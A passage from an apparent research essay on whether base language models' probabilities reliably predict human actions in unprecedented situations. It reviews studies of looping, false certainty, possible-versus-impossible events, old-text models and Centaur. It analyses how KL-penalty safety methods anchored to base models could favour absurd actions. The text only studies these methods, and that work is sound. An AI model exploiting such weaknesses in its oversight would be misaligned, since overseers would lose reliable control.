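Within a single answer, the order is reversed. Pythia 12B usually gave correct facts first, then invented some, and finally repeated itself. Sampling more randomly reduced repetition but increased invention. Asking models for facts they were sure of didn't reliably help, and it made nearly all the instruction-tuned ones invent more.

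Most of these tests used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, so they show the response this produced but not how much probability the model gave the alternatives. The models tested are also much weaker than those of late 2026, so the percentages are out of date, but the trend still matters for predicting conduct. A stronger model may respond to an unprecedented situation with a specific, believable action, and its fluency gives no sign that it is guessing. Ivgi and colleagues note that the token probabilities may not reveal this either, because once the model has begun an invented answer, the rest can be highly predictable.

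### Why an easy action keeps its probability

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) explains one way an uncertain model can come to favour a particular action. Suppose a control room has 50 equally common kinds of alarm, each with its own correct procedure. Whatever the alarm, the operators follow its procedure 90% of the time and call the supervisor the other 10%. Calling the supervisor is easy to learn because it doesn't depend on the alarm. The 50 procedures are hard to learn because the learner in this example can't tell the alarms apart.

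Let n be the number of hard actions and p the probability of the easy one. The learner must choose a single probability q₀ for the easy action and a probability qᵢ for each hard action, and use them for every alarm. Its average loss is

loss = −p · ln q₀ − [(1 − p)/n] · Σ ln qᵢ

The probabilities must sum to one. At the minimum, moving a tiny amount of probability from one action to another can't reduce the loss. This requires that

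p/q₀ = (1 − p)/(n · qᵢ) for every i

The sum of p and n copies of (1 − p)/n, one for each hard action, is also one. The common ratio is therefore 1, so q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n. With n = 50 and p = 0.1, the learner assigns 10% to the easy action and 1.8% to each hard action.

| Action when a particular alarm sounds | Operators | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Call the supervisor | 10% | 10% |
| Follow the correct procedure | 90% | 1.8% |
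| Follow one of the other 49 procedures | 0% | 88.2% |

This is the optimal constant solution again, with actions as the answers. The operators are nine times as likely to follow the correct procedure as to call the supervisor, but the learner assigns the call more than five times the probability of any one procedure. If it always takes the most probable action, it will call the supervisor every time. With p = 0.1, this happens whenever there are more than nine hard actions.

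If we sample from the learner instead, it will follow a wrong procedure 88% of the time. Operators use each of those procedures for other alarms, but none would use them for this one. The learner spreads probability only over actions that operators take for some alarm, whereas the twin hypotheses of a Bayesian mixture can put probability on behaviour that no one has ever shown.

The result assumes that the learner can't distinguish the hard actions at all, but Pipis and colleagues argue that partial confusion has a similar effect. The result also applies to actions several tokens long, since pretraining maximizes the log-probability of the whole sequence.

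The researchers tested the idea by training an 85-million-parameter Transformer to navigate small artificial mazes. Each maze had one junction with five exits. In the training examples, the walker took the correct exit 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. A model that couldn't identify the correct exit would split the 70% evenly, giving each exit 14%, less than the 30% for returning. Under greedy decoding, the trained model often went back and forth between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in only 5.5% of mazes. Picking an exit at random would have succeeded 20% of the time. When the researchers shortened the paths, which made the correct exit easier to learn, the looping almost disappeared.

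Language models that write out long chains of reasoning also get stuck in loops. Pipis and colleagues gave such models problems from a high-school mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if it repeated the same long string at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it was trained on, looped in 4%. The smaller model looped in 51% of its responses to hard problems and 13% of its responses to easy ones. The researchers also sampled 50 continuations from each model at the start of one loop. Another model judged that 34 of the larger model's continuations contained a useful insight, compared with one of the smaller model's. This result fits the explanation but doesn't show exactly how either model divided its probability among possible next steps.

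### How a loop becomes near certainty

The longer a loop continues, the higher the probability the model assigns to its continuing. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in the mazes by making one training example in a thousand a walk that only looped. These examples hardly affected the trained model's predictions at first, but after it had gone around a loop a few times, the probability it assigned to returning to the start rose towards one.

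An exact Bayesian mixture would behave in much the same way. In an ordinary walk, the probability of moving from the start to the junction is 0.7 and the probability of returning is 0.3, so the probability of one loop is 0.21. In a pure loop, both moves are certain. Each observed loop therefore multiplies the odds of a pure loop by 1/0.21, or about 4.8. If those odds start at about 1 in 1,000, a pure loop becomes more likely than an ordinary walk after five loops.

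The experiment shows that a trained network can give a rare pattern negligible weight until the network's own output raises that weight. It doesn't confirm the argument from the simplicity prior, because the pattern's initial weight came from its frequency in the training data.

### Certainty that grows away from the data

Networks trained to copy experts can fail in the opposite direction. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) studies policies for simulated robots. For each state of the robot, the policy predicts a typical action and a variance, which measures how widely the expert's actions might differ from that action. The variance should be small near the demonstrations and large elsewhere. In a task where a robot hand opens a door, the variance was small along the experts' paths but fell almost to zero away from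 them, and the problem grew worse during training.

The network uses its limited capacity to fit the states that the experts visited, and nothing in the training loss keeps the variance high elsewhere. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts by comparing a new case with stored examples, avoids this problem because its variance grows as a state becomes less similar to those examples.

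False certainty makes any penalty based on KL divergence much stronger. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, whose centres are a distance d apart, the divergence is

KL = d² / (2σ²)

If d is 0.5, the divergence is 12.5 nats when σ is 0.1 and 1,250 nats when σ is 0.01. At the smaller σ, a robot that has to stay close to the copied policy incurs a huge penalty for departing from it, even where the policy's prediction is poor.

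Rudner and colleagues tested whether the variance itself caused the problem by training robots against reference policies that had the same typical actions but different variances. The robot opened the door in nearly 100% of trials when the variance came from a Gaussian process, but in at most 20% when it came from the neural-network methods they tried.

Setting a minimum variance didn't solve the problem, because it only stops the variance from vanishing, and the variance has to increase in unfamiliar states. Averaging several separately trained networks helped somewhat, because differences between their predictions add to the total variance, but it didn't fully prevent the variance from collapsing.

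Disagreement between networks is a limited warning sign in language models too. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compared Pythia models that differed only in the random seed used in training. Their disagreement about recent text shrank as the models grew, and shrank faster on easily predicted tokens than on hard ones. Larger models may agree more because they have learned more, but they could also share the same errors.

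### What favours spreading and what favours false certainty

The type of loss alone doesn't determine whether a network's predicted spread widens or narrows on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues and Rudner and colleagues both used the same kind of loss to train networks to predict an average and a spread. The spread widened for unfamiliar images in Kang and colleagues' experiments but narrowed for unfamiliar robot states in Rudner and colleagues'. The image networks had inputs with many dimensions, which Kang and colleagues treat as a condition of their hypothesis. The robot hand's state had only 39 dimensions, and its policy learned from 25 demonstrations of 200 steps each. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

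A network seems most likely to spread probability across actions when it recognizes little in the input and falls back on the overall frequencies it learned, or when it can't distinguish situations that call for different actions. Exposure to uncertainty during training should also make spreading more likely. Text is full of points where many continuations are reasonable, and a model that is too confident at those points has a higher loss. Pretraining therefore teaches a language model to spread probability, while fitting a policy to a few consistent experts does much less to teach this.

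False certainty is more likely when an unfamiliar input strongly activates a familiar pattern, as the noisy faces did, or when a model is continuing a pattern from its own earlier output. It can also arise when a network has to predict its own uncertainty where there is no data to check the prediction against.

If a base model given the warehouse robot story can't identify which of a night manager's usual responses fits, it may spread probability over many of them, including some that make no sense in this case. If the story closely resembles science fiction about machines that reproduce, the model may assign high probability to a dramatic response that few real managers would choose. If it treats the order as routine, it may assign just as high a probability to the manager signing for the parts. The model's uncertainty depends on which familiar patterns it detects in the text, so it can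 be confident even when the event is new.

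## Whether model probabilities separate unusual events from impossible ones

When something unprecedented happens, the sensible response is often unusual too. A night manager whose sorting robot has begun ordering parts for a second robot might cut the power to the whole building or wake a lawyer at home. A useful model must assign these actions a higher probability than impossible ones, such as cancelling the order with a rainbow. It can't do this just by favouring what people usually do, since few managers have ever cut the power or woken a lawyer for this reason, and none have cancelled an order with a rainbow.

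Mistakes in this ranking matter most when developers use the model's probabilities as a standard for a system's behaviour. Suppose a base model gives a sensible but unusual action a probability of 1 in 100,000 and an absurd one a probability of 1 in 10,000. A system certain to take the sensible action would have a KL divergence of 11.5 nats from the base model, compared with 9.2 nats for a system certain to take the absurd one. A penalty on KL divergence would therefore favour the absurd action.

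### Possible, typical and related

Typical events are possible, and the words for them are usually related to the rest of the sentence. A model can therefore seem to know what is possible when it is really following typicality or word association. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, separated the three properties by changing one word at a time in sentences from psychological experiments on reading. One set began "The cure for the disease was discovered by the":

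| Last word | Possible | Typical | Related to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| patient | yes | no | yes |
| guest | yes | no | no |
| medication | no | no | yes |
| stamp | no | no | no |

The impossible sentences all give a lifeless thing a role that only a living being can fill. For each pair of sentences, a model was correct if it gave the possible one the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers tested 35 base models from ten families, with 154 pairs for each English comparison and 57 for each Mandarin one.

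When the possible event was typical, the models usually ranked it above the impossible one, though less reliably if the impossible word was related to the context. They did worse when the possible event was unusual, and worst when the possible word was also unrelated to the context and the impossible word was related. For example, "The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" is odd but possible, while "The car was given a parking ticket by the brake" is impossible. Here the association between cars and brakes outweighed the fact that brakes can't write tickets. On pairs like this, every model scored at or below chance, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral.

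Michaelov and colleagues then estimated the effect of each property while holding the others fixed. Typicality, relatedness and word frequency each affected the scores. The researchers consider frequency a possible confound because a model can assign a higher probability to a common word that makes an event impossible than to a rare word that keeps it possible.

The researchers tested Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters at 20 points during training. Accuracy on the hardest pairs, like the explorer and the brake, never rose above chance, and if anything the larger models got slightly worse. Accuracy on the other comparisons generally improved during training. All of these models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the trend may not have continued. The test also covers only one kind of impossibility.

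### From probable to inconceivable

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They wrote 70 openings, each with endings of four kinds:

| Opening | Probable | Improbable | Impossible | Inconceivable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking a cake inside | an oven | an airfryer | a freezer | a sigh |
| Chilling a drink using | ice | snow | fire | yesterday |
| Washing your hair with | shampoo | detergent | a rainbow | applause |

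An impossible event breaks the laws of the real world, but we can picture it in a fantasy. We can't picture an inconceivable event even in a fantasy, because it has an abstract idea in place of an object.

The researchers asked 149 people to sort the events into the four categories, and another 50 to rate how likely each event was on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Category | Sorted as the researchers intended | Average likelihood rating |
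|---|---|---|
| Probable | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | 83% | 4.2 |

People often disagreed with the researchers about the middle categories, calling 36% of the improbable events probable and 12% of the impossible ones improbable. They could usually tell impossible events from inconceivable ones, but their likelihood ratings for the two did not differ significantly.

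Hu and colleagues then measured the surprisal of each ending, which is the negative logarithm of its probability, averaged over its tokens. In all five models they tested, three sizes of GPT-2 and two of Llama 3, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings. A model that predicts from the frequencies of word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text did not separate the four categories. During the training of OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, the gap between improbable and impossible events appeared later than the gaps between the other neighbouring categories.

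Surprisal predicted people's ratings well overall, but not at the low end of the scale. People rated nearly all the impossible and inconceivable events close to zero, but the models' surprisal varied widely among them, so a model can give one impossible event a much higher probability than another.

### Why the conclusions differ

Both studies found that base models can partly distinguish possible events from impossible ones, but have the most trouble when the possible event is merely unusual. The studies differ mainly in their comparisons. Hu and colleagues compared categories without separately varying how closely the ending was related to the opening. Many of their improbable endings were closely related to it, since an airfryer cooks and detergent washes. Michaelov and colleagues included pairs in which word association favours the wrong answer.

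A calculation with invented numbers shows how a model could produce both results. Suppose it makes related words 50 times as likely as unrelated ones, and impossible words one-twentieth as likely as possible ones. If "explorer" is assigned a relative probability of 1, the four endings of the parking-ticket sentence have the following relative probabilities.

| Last word | Possible | Related | Relative probability |
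|---|---|---|---|
| delinquent | yes | yes | 50 |
| explorer | yes | no | 1 |
| brake | no | yes | 2.5 |
| stamp | no | no | 0.05 |

The possible words are 20 times as likely as the impossible ones on average, but "brake" still beats "explorer".

An earlier experiment that Michaelov and colleagues describe fits this explanation. Jones and colleagues (2022) used sentences about someone who forgot a pillow on a camping trip and filled an old sweater with clothes, leaves or water. Leaves are an unusual choice but would work, unlike water. The sentences balanced the workable and unworkable options for relatedness, and GPT-3 gave the workable ones a higher probability on average. Two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, did not do so consistently.

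Results may also depend on the subject matter. Hu and colleagues' events depend on physical facts, such as what a freezer does to a cake. They contrast their results with those of Kauf and colleagues (2023), who found that models were poor at telling likely events from unlikely ones in pairs like "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". Hu and colleagues suggest that facts about people may depend more on context. Predicting what a person will do in a new situation requires much of this social knowledge, so success with physical events may not carry over.

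*Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) reports that models' internal representations distinguish unusual events from impossible ones better than their output probabilities do. A model could represent internally that a brake can't issue a ticket and still give "brake" the higher probability. A safety method that uses only the output probabilities would miss the information in the internal representations.

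### Stories that promise a surprise

Context can tell a reader to expect something unusual. In reading experiments, people were told that Mary was either boring or surprising, then read a sentence in which she digs a hole with either a shovel or a fork. When Mary was surprising, people tended to find the fork version easier to read than the shovel version by the end of the sentence. *Unpredictable But Expected* (Liu, Oh and Demberg, 2026) tested whether nine Llama and Qwen models, four of them base models, show the same reversal.

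In all nine, the word "surprising" made the fork more likely and the shovel less likely, but the shovel remained more likely than the fork. The researchers point out that a surprising person could dig with countless odd tools, and a model has to divide its probability among them. If the shovel's probability fell from 90% to 20%, and the other 80% were spread evenly over 100 odd tools, the shovel would still be 25 times as likely as the fork.

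Liu, Oh and Demberg also sampled 100 completions per item from five models and measured their entropy, which is higher when the answers are more varied. When Mary was described as surprising, the entropy of the models' answers rose from 1.77 to 2.04, while that of people's answers rose much more, from 1.62 to 2.56. The models' answers also became less typical. The effect was smaller when Mary was telling a friend about a dream instead of her day, and it was inconsistent when only the grammar signalled a surprise, as in "What she was digging the hole with was". When reasoning models instead rated how well each tool fitted the story, the word "surprising" raised the fork's rating more than the shovel's. The researchers conclude that models use reasoning to work out what fits a surprising context, and that their next-word probabilities don't fully reflect this.

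A flatter distribution isn't necessarily more sensible, because it can give extra probability to impossible answers as well as useful ones. The study scored an answer's typicality by how often two other language models named the same object for the ordinary version of the scene. A clever improvised tool and an impossible one could both score near zero, so the scores don't show how much of the extra probability went to each.

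The results suggest that a model's predictions about an extraordinary event will depend on how the story is told. If the warehouse story says that the night manager never does things by the book, the model should spread its probability over more unusual actions, though turning off the robot may remain the most likely one. The event itself might have a similar effect, because writers seldom follow an extraordinary event with a dull reaction. Hu and colleagues discuss this reporting bias, along with the influence of fiction. Although dragons don't exist, "dragon" is a very likely word after "fire-breathing" in a sentence about a wizard plucking a scale. But the models that Liu, Oh and Demberg tested responded mainly to explicit cues, so we can't assume that a strange event alone would spread out their predictions.

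### Models trained only on old text

Models trained on old text offer a different test, because events after their cutoff are absent from their training data but certainly possible. The largest is talkie, which Levine and colleagues trained on 260 billion tokens. The probability it assigned to descriptions of historical events, taken from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day", fell after its 1930 cutoff and then levelled off.

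The researchers measured surprise in bits per byte, the negative base-2 logarithm of a description's probability, divided by the description's length in bytes. A byte is usually one letter or space, so at 1 bit per byte, a 100-letter description has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Dividing by length allows a fair comparison between short and long descriptions.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, repeated the test with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025. They included their own model, TypewriterLM, and several others with early cutoffs. The table gives each model's average surprise in bits per byte, using the base version or the only one available.

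| Model | Cutoff | Events before | Events after |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.671 | 2.254 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 |

For talkie, the increase makes a 100-letter description about a hundred trillion times less likely. The surprise of a modern model, Llama 3.1 8B, stayed roughly flat over the same centuries and fell slightly for recent decades, so the later descriptions aren't simply harder to predict. Llama's surprise rose from 0.855 to 1.214 for events after its 2023 cutoff, but there were only 38 of those.

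### Leaked text and changed vocabulary

Leaks make later events look less surprising than they should. Levine and colleagues filtered their corpus for anachronisms, but an earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to series catalogued under the year of their first volume. One leak gave the model information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, and probably came from a report on American mineral resources that first appeared in 1882. The other gave an early version information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and probably came from a congressional journal that began in 1789.

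The researchers found few leaks when they questioned the models directly. The chat version of talkie gave correct details beyond those in the question for 53.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of events after it. There could still be subtler leaks, because the models also failed to recall many events from before their cutoffs.

A model may find a description surprising only because of its wording. Luo and colleagues scored each event's year along with its description, so a date such as 1964, which is rare in old books, could make an event seem surprising whatever happened. They also tested the effect of style by having models choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. When they rewrote the scenes in older prose, changing "baking cookies" to something like baking biscuits at the hearth, the accuracy of a modern model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while TypewriterLM's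 rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. *Chronologic* (2026) found a similar problem with questions about the past. Modern models sometimes did worse than random guessing because they assigned higher probability to modern-sounding answers than to authentic ones.

In *Lüshi-1840*, Alex Liu (2026) makes the best attempt to separate these influences by training a model on classical Chinese books written before 1840. A first attempt to date the books assigned each one to the first dynasty named in its opening lines, which placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. After redating the books, Liu tested the model on a history of the Qing dynasty compiled in the twentieth century. Relative to a modern model's, its surprisal was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820.

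But other models of older Chinese text also showed a rise of 9% to 20%, including one trained on the test book itself. To find the cause, Alex Liu trained smaller models that differed only in their training text. Adding court records and other books from after the cutoff reduced the rise from 33% to 16%. The two models' predictions began to diverge in the 1820s, when the added records start. Another model, trained without any books labelled as Qing, showed 17% higher surprise on passages about the years after 1840 than the model with the 1840 cutoff, although neither was trained on text about those years. The difference arose because the model with the 1840 cutoff was trained on more Qing official prose. Alex Liu concludes that the test measures how much the training text overlaps with the sources of the test text.

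The low probability a model assigns to later events is therefore weak evidence about which events it treats as possible, and it doesn't show that the model fails to distinguish new events from impossible ones. To show that, we would need to compare real later events, such as a moon landing, with impossible ones described in equally unfamiliar words, such as the moon signing a treaty. Levine et al. and Luo et al. scored only real events.

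Some models respond to an unfamiliar idea by connecting it to something they know. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) gave the word "computer" to a model trained on nineteenth-century text, and the model moved from calculation to statistics and ended up describing an enlarged lung. The Chinese model explained "fire-wheel carriage", an early word for a train, as a carriage with the force of fire. Both models relied on familiar ideas, which produced a good guess for the train and a useless one for the computer. Given the story of the warehouse robot, a model like these might treat the machine as a disobedient servant and predict that the manager will scold it.

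## How well models predict people in experiments they have not seen

Psychologists and economists have recorded millions of choices that people made, and we can check a model's predictions against them. We can't check its prediction of what a night manager would do about a robot that orders parts for a second robot, because nobody knows what the manager would do. Since 2025, several groups have used the recorded choices to test the first condition that the safety methods depend on, that the model predicts people correctly.

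### Scoring a prediction

Researchers write out an experiment as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw and what the participant chose. They cut the text off just before a choice, for example after "You press", and read the probability that the model gives to each key. The usual score is the negative log-likelihood of the keys the participant pressed, averaged over the choices. This is the pretraining loss calculated only on the choices, and lower is better.

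Suppose people choose between two options, and a model gives one person's choice a probability of 80% and another's 30%. The log losses are 0.22 and 1.20 nats, which average 0.71. This is slightly worse than the 0.69 the model would get by giving both options 50% every time.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur, a model to predict human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 70B by training it further on Psych-101, a dataset of about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. Only the participants' choices counted towards the loss. The fine-tuning left Llama's own parameters unchanged and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

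The researchers then tested Centaur in situations increasingly unlike those in its training data. They started with familiar experiments, using the tenth of participants they had held back from training. Next they changed the story around a familiar task, the "two-step task", in which a player's first choice affects which options come up next, and the second choice may win a reward. Psych-101 contains a version with spaceships that fly to planets in search of treasure, and they tested Centaur on a version with magic carpets.

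Another test changed the structure of a task by having people choose among three slot machines. Psych-101 includes games with two machines and games with more than three, but none with exactly three. The test least like the training data used logical reasoning questions based on a law school admission test. The researchers had deliberately left logical reasoning out of the training data.

| Test | Centaur | Untuned Llama | Cognitive model |
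|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

Psychologists designed the cognitive models for particular kinds of task. On the magic-carpet task, Centaur's score of 0.51 means that it typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of 60%. The cognitive model typically gave it 54% and Llama 53%, while guessing between the two options would give 50%.

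Llama's scores are the most relevant here because the safety methods use a base model, and Llama is the only base model in the table. It had learned something about how people choose, but in the magic carpet experiment it predicted their choices barely better than chance. In six more kinds of new experiment, including moral decisions and economic games, Centaur predicted people well, while models without fine-tuning did so only sometimes. Fine-tuning on human choices clearly helped, and a base model has not had that training.

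### Whether Centaur uses the task

Several critics argued in 2025 that Centaur relies on patterns in a participant's earlier choices and makes little use of the task. Someone who has pressed the same key ten times in a row will probably press it again, whatever the experiment is about. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could beat cognitive models even with the task removed from the text. In other experiments, they removed the earlier choices, and Centaur did worse than the cognitive models.

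Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur predicts people best and replaced the instructions with one to always output the letter J. If Centaur had followed this instruction, its predictions would have been very poor. Instead, it still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks and untuned Llama on two. When Liu and Ding deleted everything except the list of earlier choices, Centaur beat the cognitive models on two of the four. But it always did significantly better with the original text, so it was making some use of the text they had changed or deleted.

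Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. I don't think the J test shows much about prediction, though.

The rest of the text showed participants pressing other keys as well, so a reader who understood the order perfectly would notice that nobody was following it and would predict that this would continue.

A more thorough test came in August 2026. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned fourteen smaller models on Psych-101, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters. They then removed parts of the text from 27 experiments and measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

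R = (ln k − loss after removal) / (ln k − loss before removal)

Here k is the number of options and ln k is the loss from guessing. R is 1 if the removal does not worsen the model's predictions and 0 if the model then does no better than guessing. Averaged over eight of the models, R was 0.84 without the instructions. When the researchers also replaced what participants saw and the feedback they received with vague phrases like "a shape" and "some points", R fell to −0.12. When the models had only the earlier choices, it was −0.26. Earlier choices alone are therefore not generally enough to predict what people will do, even if they were enough in some of the experiments Xie and Zhu examined.

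A well-calibrated model that is missing information should at worst do as well as guessing. The negative values mean that these models did worse, so they must have been confidently wrong. Part of the loss may have come from how strange the edited text was, in which case the figures overstate how much the models normally rely on the missing details. The test also used Oh and Gobet's own models, not Centaur.

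### Predicting the next choice and acting alone

In the tests so far, the model is given the participant's actual earlier choices before it predicts each new one. A model that imitates people by acting has only its own earlier actions to go on. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain how a model can predict people's choices well but imitate them badly when it acts. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the odds swap after 50 rounds. People soon change machines. A rule of repeating the last choice predicts nearly all of their choices, missing only the switch. If the same rule is used to play the game, it may never switch machines.

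Namazova and colleagues found some of this in Centaur. It predicted choices in the slot-machine game better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. Llama's play looked more natural. The comparison has two weaknesses. A standard learning formula simulated the "participants" in this game, and the Llama model was instruction-tuned.

They used human data for the "horizon task", in which people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur didn't show this difference when it played alone. Binz and colleagues had reported success on the same kind of test, where Centaur averaged 54.1 points to people's 52.8 and explored to a similar degree. The two groups measured different things, and a model can match people's average score without changing its behaviour when people would change theirs.

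Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on a card-sorting test that was not in its training data. The player has to work out a hidden sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur predicted people's choices less accurately than a model designed for the test, and when it played on its own it made many more errors than people do.

Other critics found behaviour that no person could produce. O'Grady (2025), in a news article for *Science*, reports complaints that Centaur can recall far too many digits and respond at superhuman speed. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, say it behaves in "wildly implausible" ways when given absurd instructions or simple changes to an experiment. These are small examples of a model assigning probability to actions that the people it imitates would never take.

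*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition. A safety method needs only accurate predictions of behaviour, so this objection matters less here than in psychology. Still, if a model doesn't represent why people choose as they do, we have less reason to trust it in a new situation.

### New experiments

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest thing to a reply from Centaur's creators. The paper introduced Psych-201, a dataset of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, 3.5 times the size of Psych-101. On tasks that weren't in its training data, Centaur predicted people better than its base model did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. Its training therefore carried over to new tasks, but this result doesn't settle what information it was using.

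Oh and Gobet used 18 of the new experiments to test their smaller models. All fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best untuned one, Qwen3-14B, in familiar experiments, but only three did in the new ones. The comparison is a little unfair to the fine-tuned models because most of them are much smaller than Qwen3-14B, though they still beat it in the familiar experiments.

Making a fine-tuned Qwen model ten times larger reduced its loss by 0.104 nats on new experiments but only 0.014 on familiar ones. Without fine-tuning, the same increase in size reduced the loss on new experiments by 0.118 nats. Larger base models therefore seem to contain more information about people that applies to new experiments, and fine-tuning on a fixed set of experiments doesn't replace it.

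*Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, October 2026) tested another kind of transfer by training a model, also called Cross-Centaur, to use a person's choices in one task to predict that person's choices in another. Most datasets record each person in a single experiment, but Asano and colleagues collected 261,551 decisions from 591 people who each did several of twelve tasks.

Cross-Centaur predicted new participants in familiar tasks better than a model trained only on Psych-101, with a loss 0.03 to 0.08 nats lower. Its predictions got worse when it was given another participant's earlier choices, so it was learning something about the individual. But the gain almost disappeared when a task was left out of training. It averaged about 0.006 nats over the twelve tasks, and on three of them Cross-Centaur did slightly worse than the Psych-101 model.

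Asano and colleagues call their comparison model Centaur, but they made it by training Qwen3-8B on Psych-101. It predicted slot-machine choices better than untuned Qwen3-8B did, but did worse on tasks about risk and delay and on tasks about categories and estimates. Training on millions of human choices can thus make a model worse at predicting people in tasks that differ from those it trained on.

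### Base models and assistants

Base models seem to have an advantage at predicting people because they have not been trained to be helpful. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with the assistants their developers made from them. They used 10,050 decisions from multi-round games in which people bargained over money, decided whether to trust a seller, negotiated a price, or chose whether to cooperate. The winner of each pair was the model whose probabilities correlated more strongly with what people did. After excluding pairs that handled a game badly, they also compared the models on single-round games and on choices between lotteries.

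| Setting | Base model wins | Assistant wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 to 22 in the games with several rounds, but assistants won both of the other comparisons. Assistants also won in the first round of the multi-round games, by 61 to 32 in bargaining and 39 to 33 in negotiation. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4 in bargaining.

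Shapira and colleagues think that assistant training moves a model's predictions towards what people are supposed to do. That helps in simple games, where people stay fairly close to the textbook solution, but makes predictions worse once people start to bluff and retaliate. An unprecedented situation is more like the first round of a game than a later one, since the model has no record of how anyone behaved in it. If this explanation is right, the large advantage of base models may not apply in unprecedented situations, where it matters most for the safety methods.

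Binz and colleagues (2026) found a more general advantage for base models, which predicted people in Psych-201 better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The gap was larger in newer models. These results may not conflict with those of Shapira and colleagues, because the Psych-201 transcripts include each participant's earlier choices, as the later rounds of a game do. Base models also improved from one generation of Qwen to the next. We don't know whether this holds for the strongest models of late 2026, because their developers generally don't release the base versions.

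A model's predictions can correlate with people's choices even when the model gives all the valid choices together little probability. Shapira and colleagues divided the probability of each valid choice by the total for all valid choices, which leaves out anything else the model might have written. In their standard format, base models gave valid choices about 90% of the probability, but with some simpler prompts the total fell below 10%.

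Suppose a base model gives "accept" a probability of 0.06 and "reject" 0.02. Dividing each by their sum gives accepting a probability of 75%, which looks like a sensible prediction. But a KL penalty uses the original probabilities, so a policy that always accepts would diverge from the base model by 2.8 nats instead of 0.3. The other 92% may be on other wordings or unrelated text, and a change in formatting can alter the penalty on an action even if the action is the same.

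### Surveys and invented games

Most of these experiments involve repeated choices with small rewards. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, studied responses closer to ordinary opinions and judgements. They collected 2.9 million responses from 210 American social science experiments, fine-tuned models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. In a typical question, people read a headline and then rate, from 1 to 7, how worried they are about the economy.

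The researchers used the Wasserstein distance to compare the distribution of the model's answers with the distribution of people's. This is the average distance you would have to move the model's answers along the scale to match people's, with the whole scale counted as 1.

| Source of answers | Distance from people's answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B before fine-tuning | 0.219 |
| Qwen2.5-14B before fine-tuning | 0.205 |
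| Equal probability for every answer | 0.203 |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 |
| Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning | 0.153 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after fine-tuning | 0.151 |
| Resampled human answers | 0.125 |

Before fine-tuning, the two open models predicted people's answers no better than an even spread across the options. Both were already instruction-tuned, so we can't infer from this result how a true base model would do. Fine-tuning closed more than half the gap between an even spread and the practical limit, which is the distance between people's answers and a random resample of them. A distance of 0.151 is about 0.9 points on a scale from 1 to 7.

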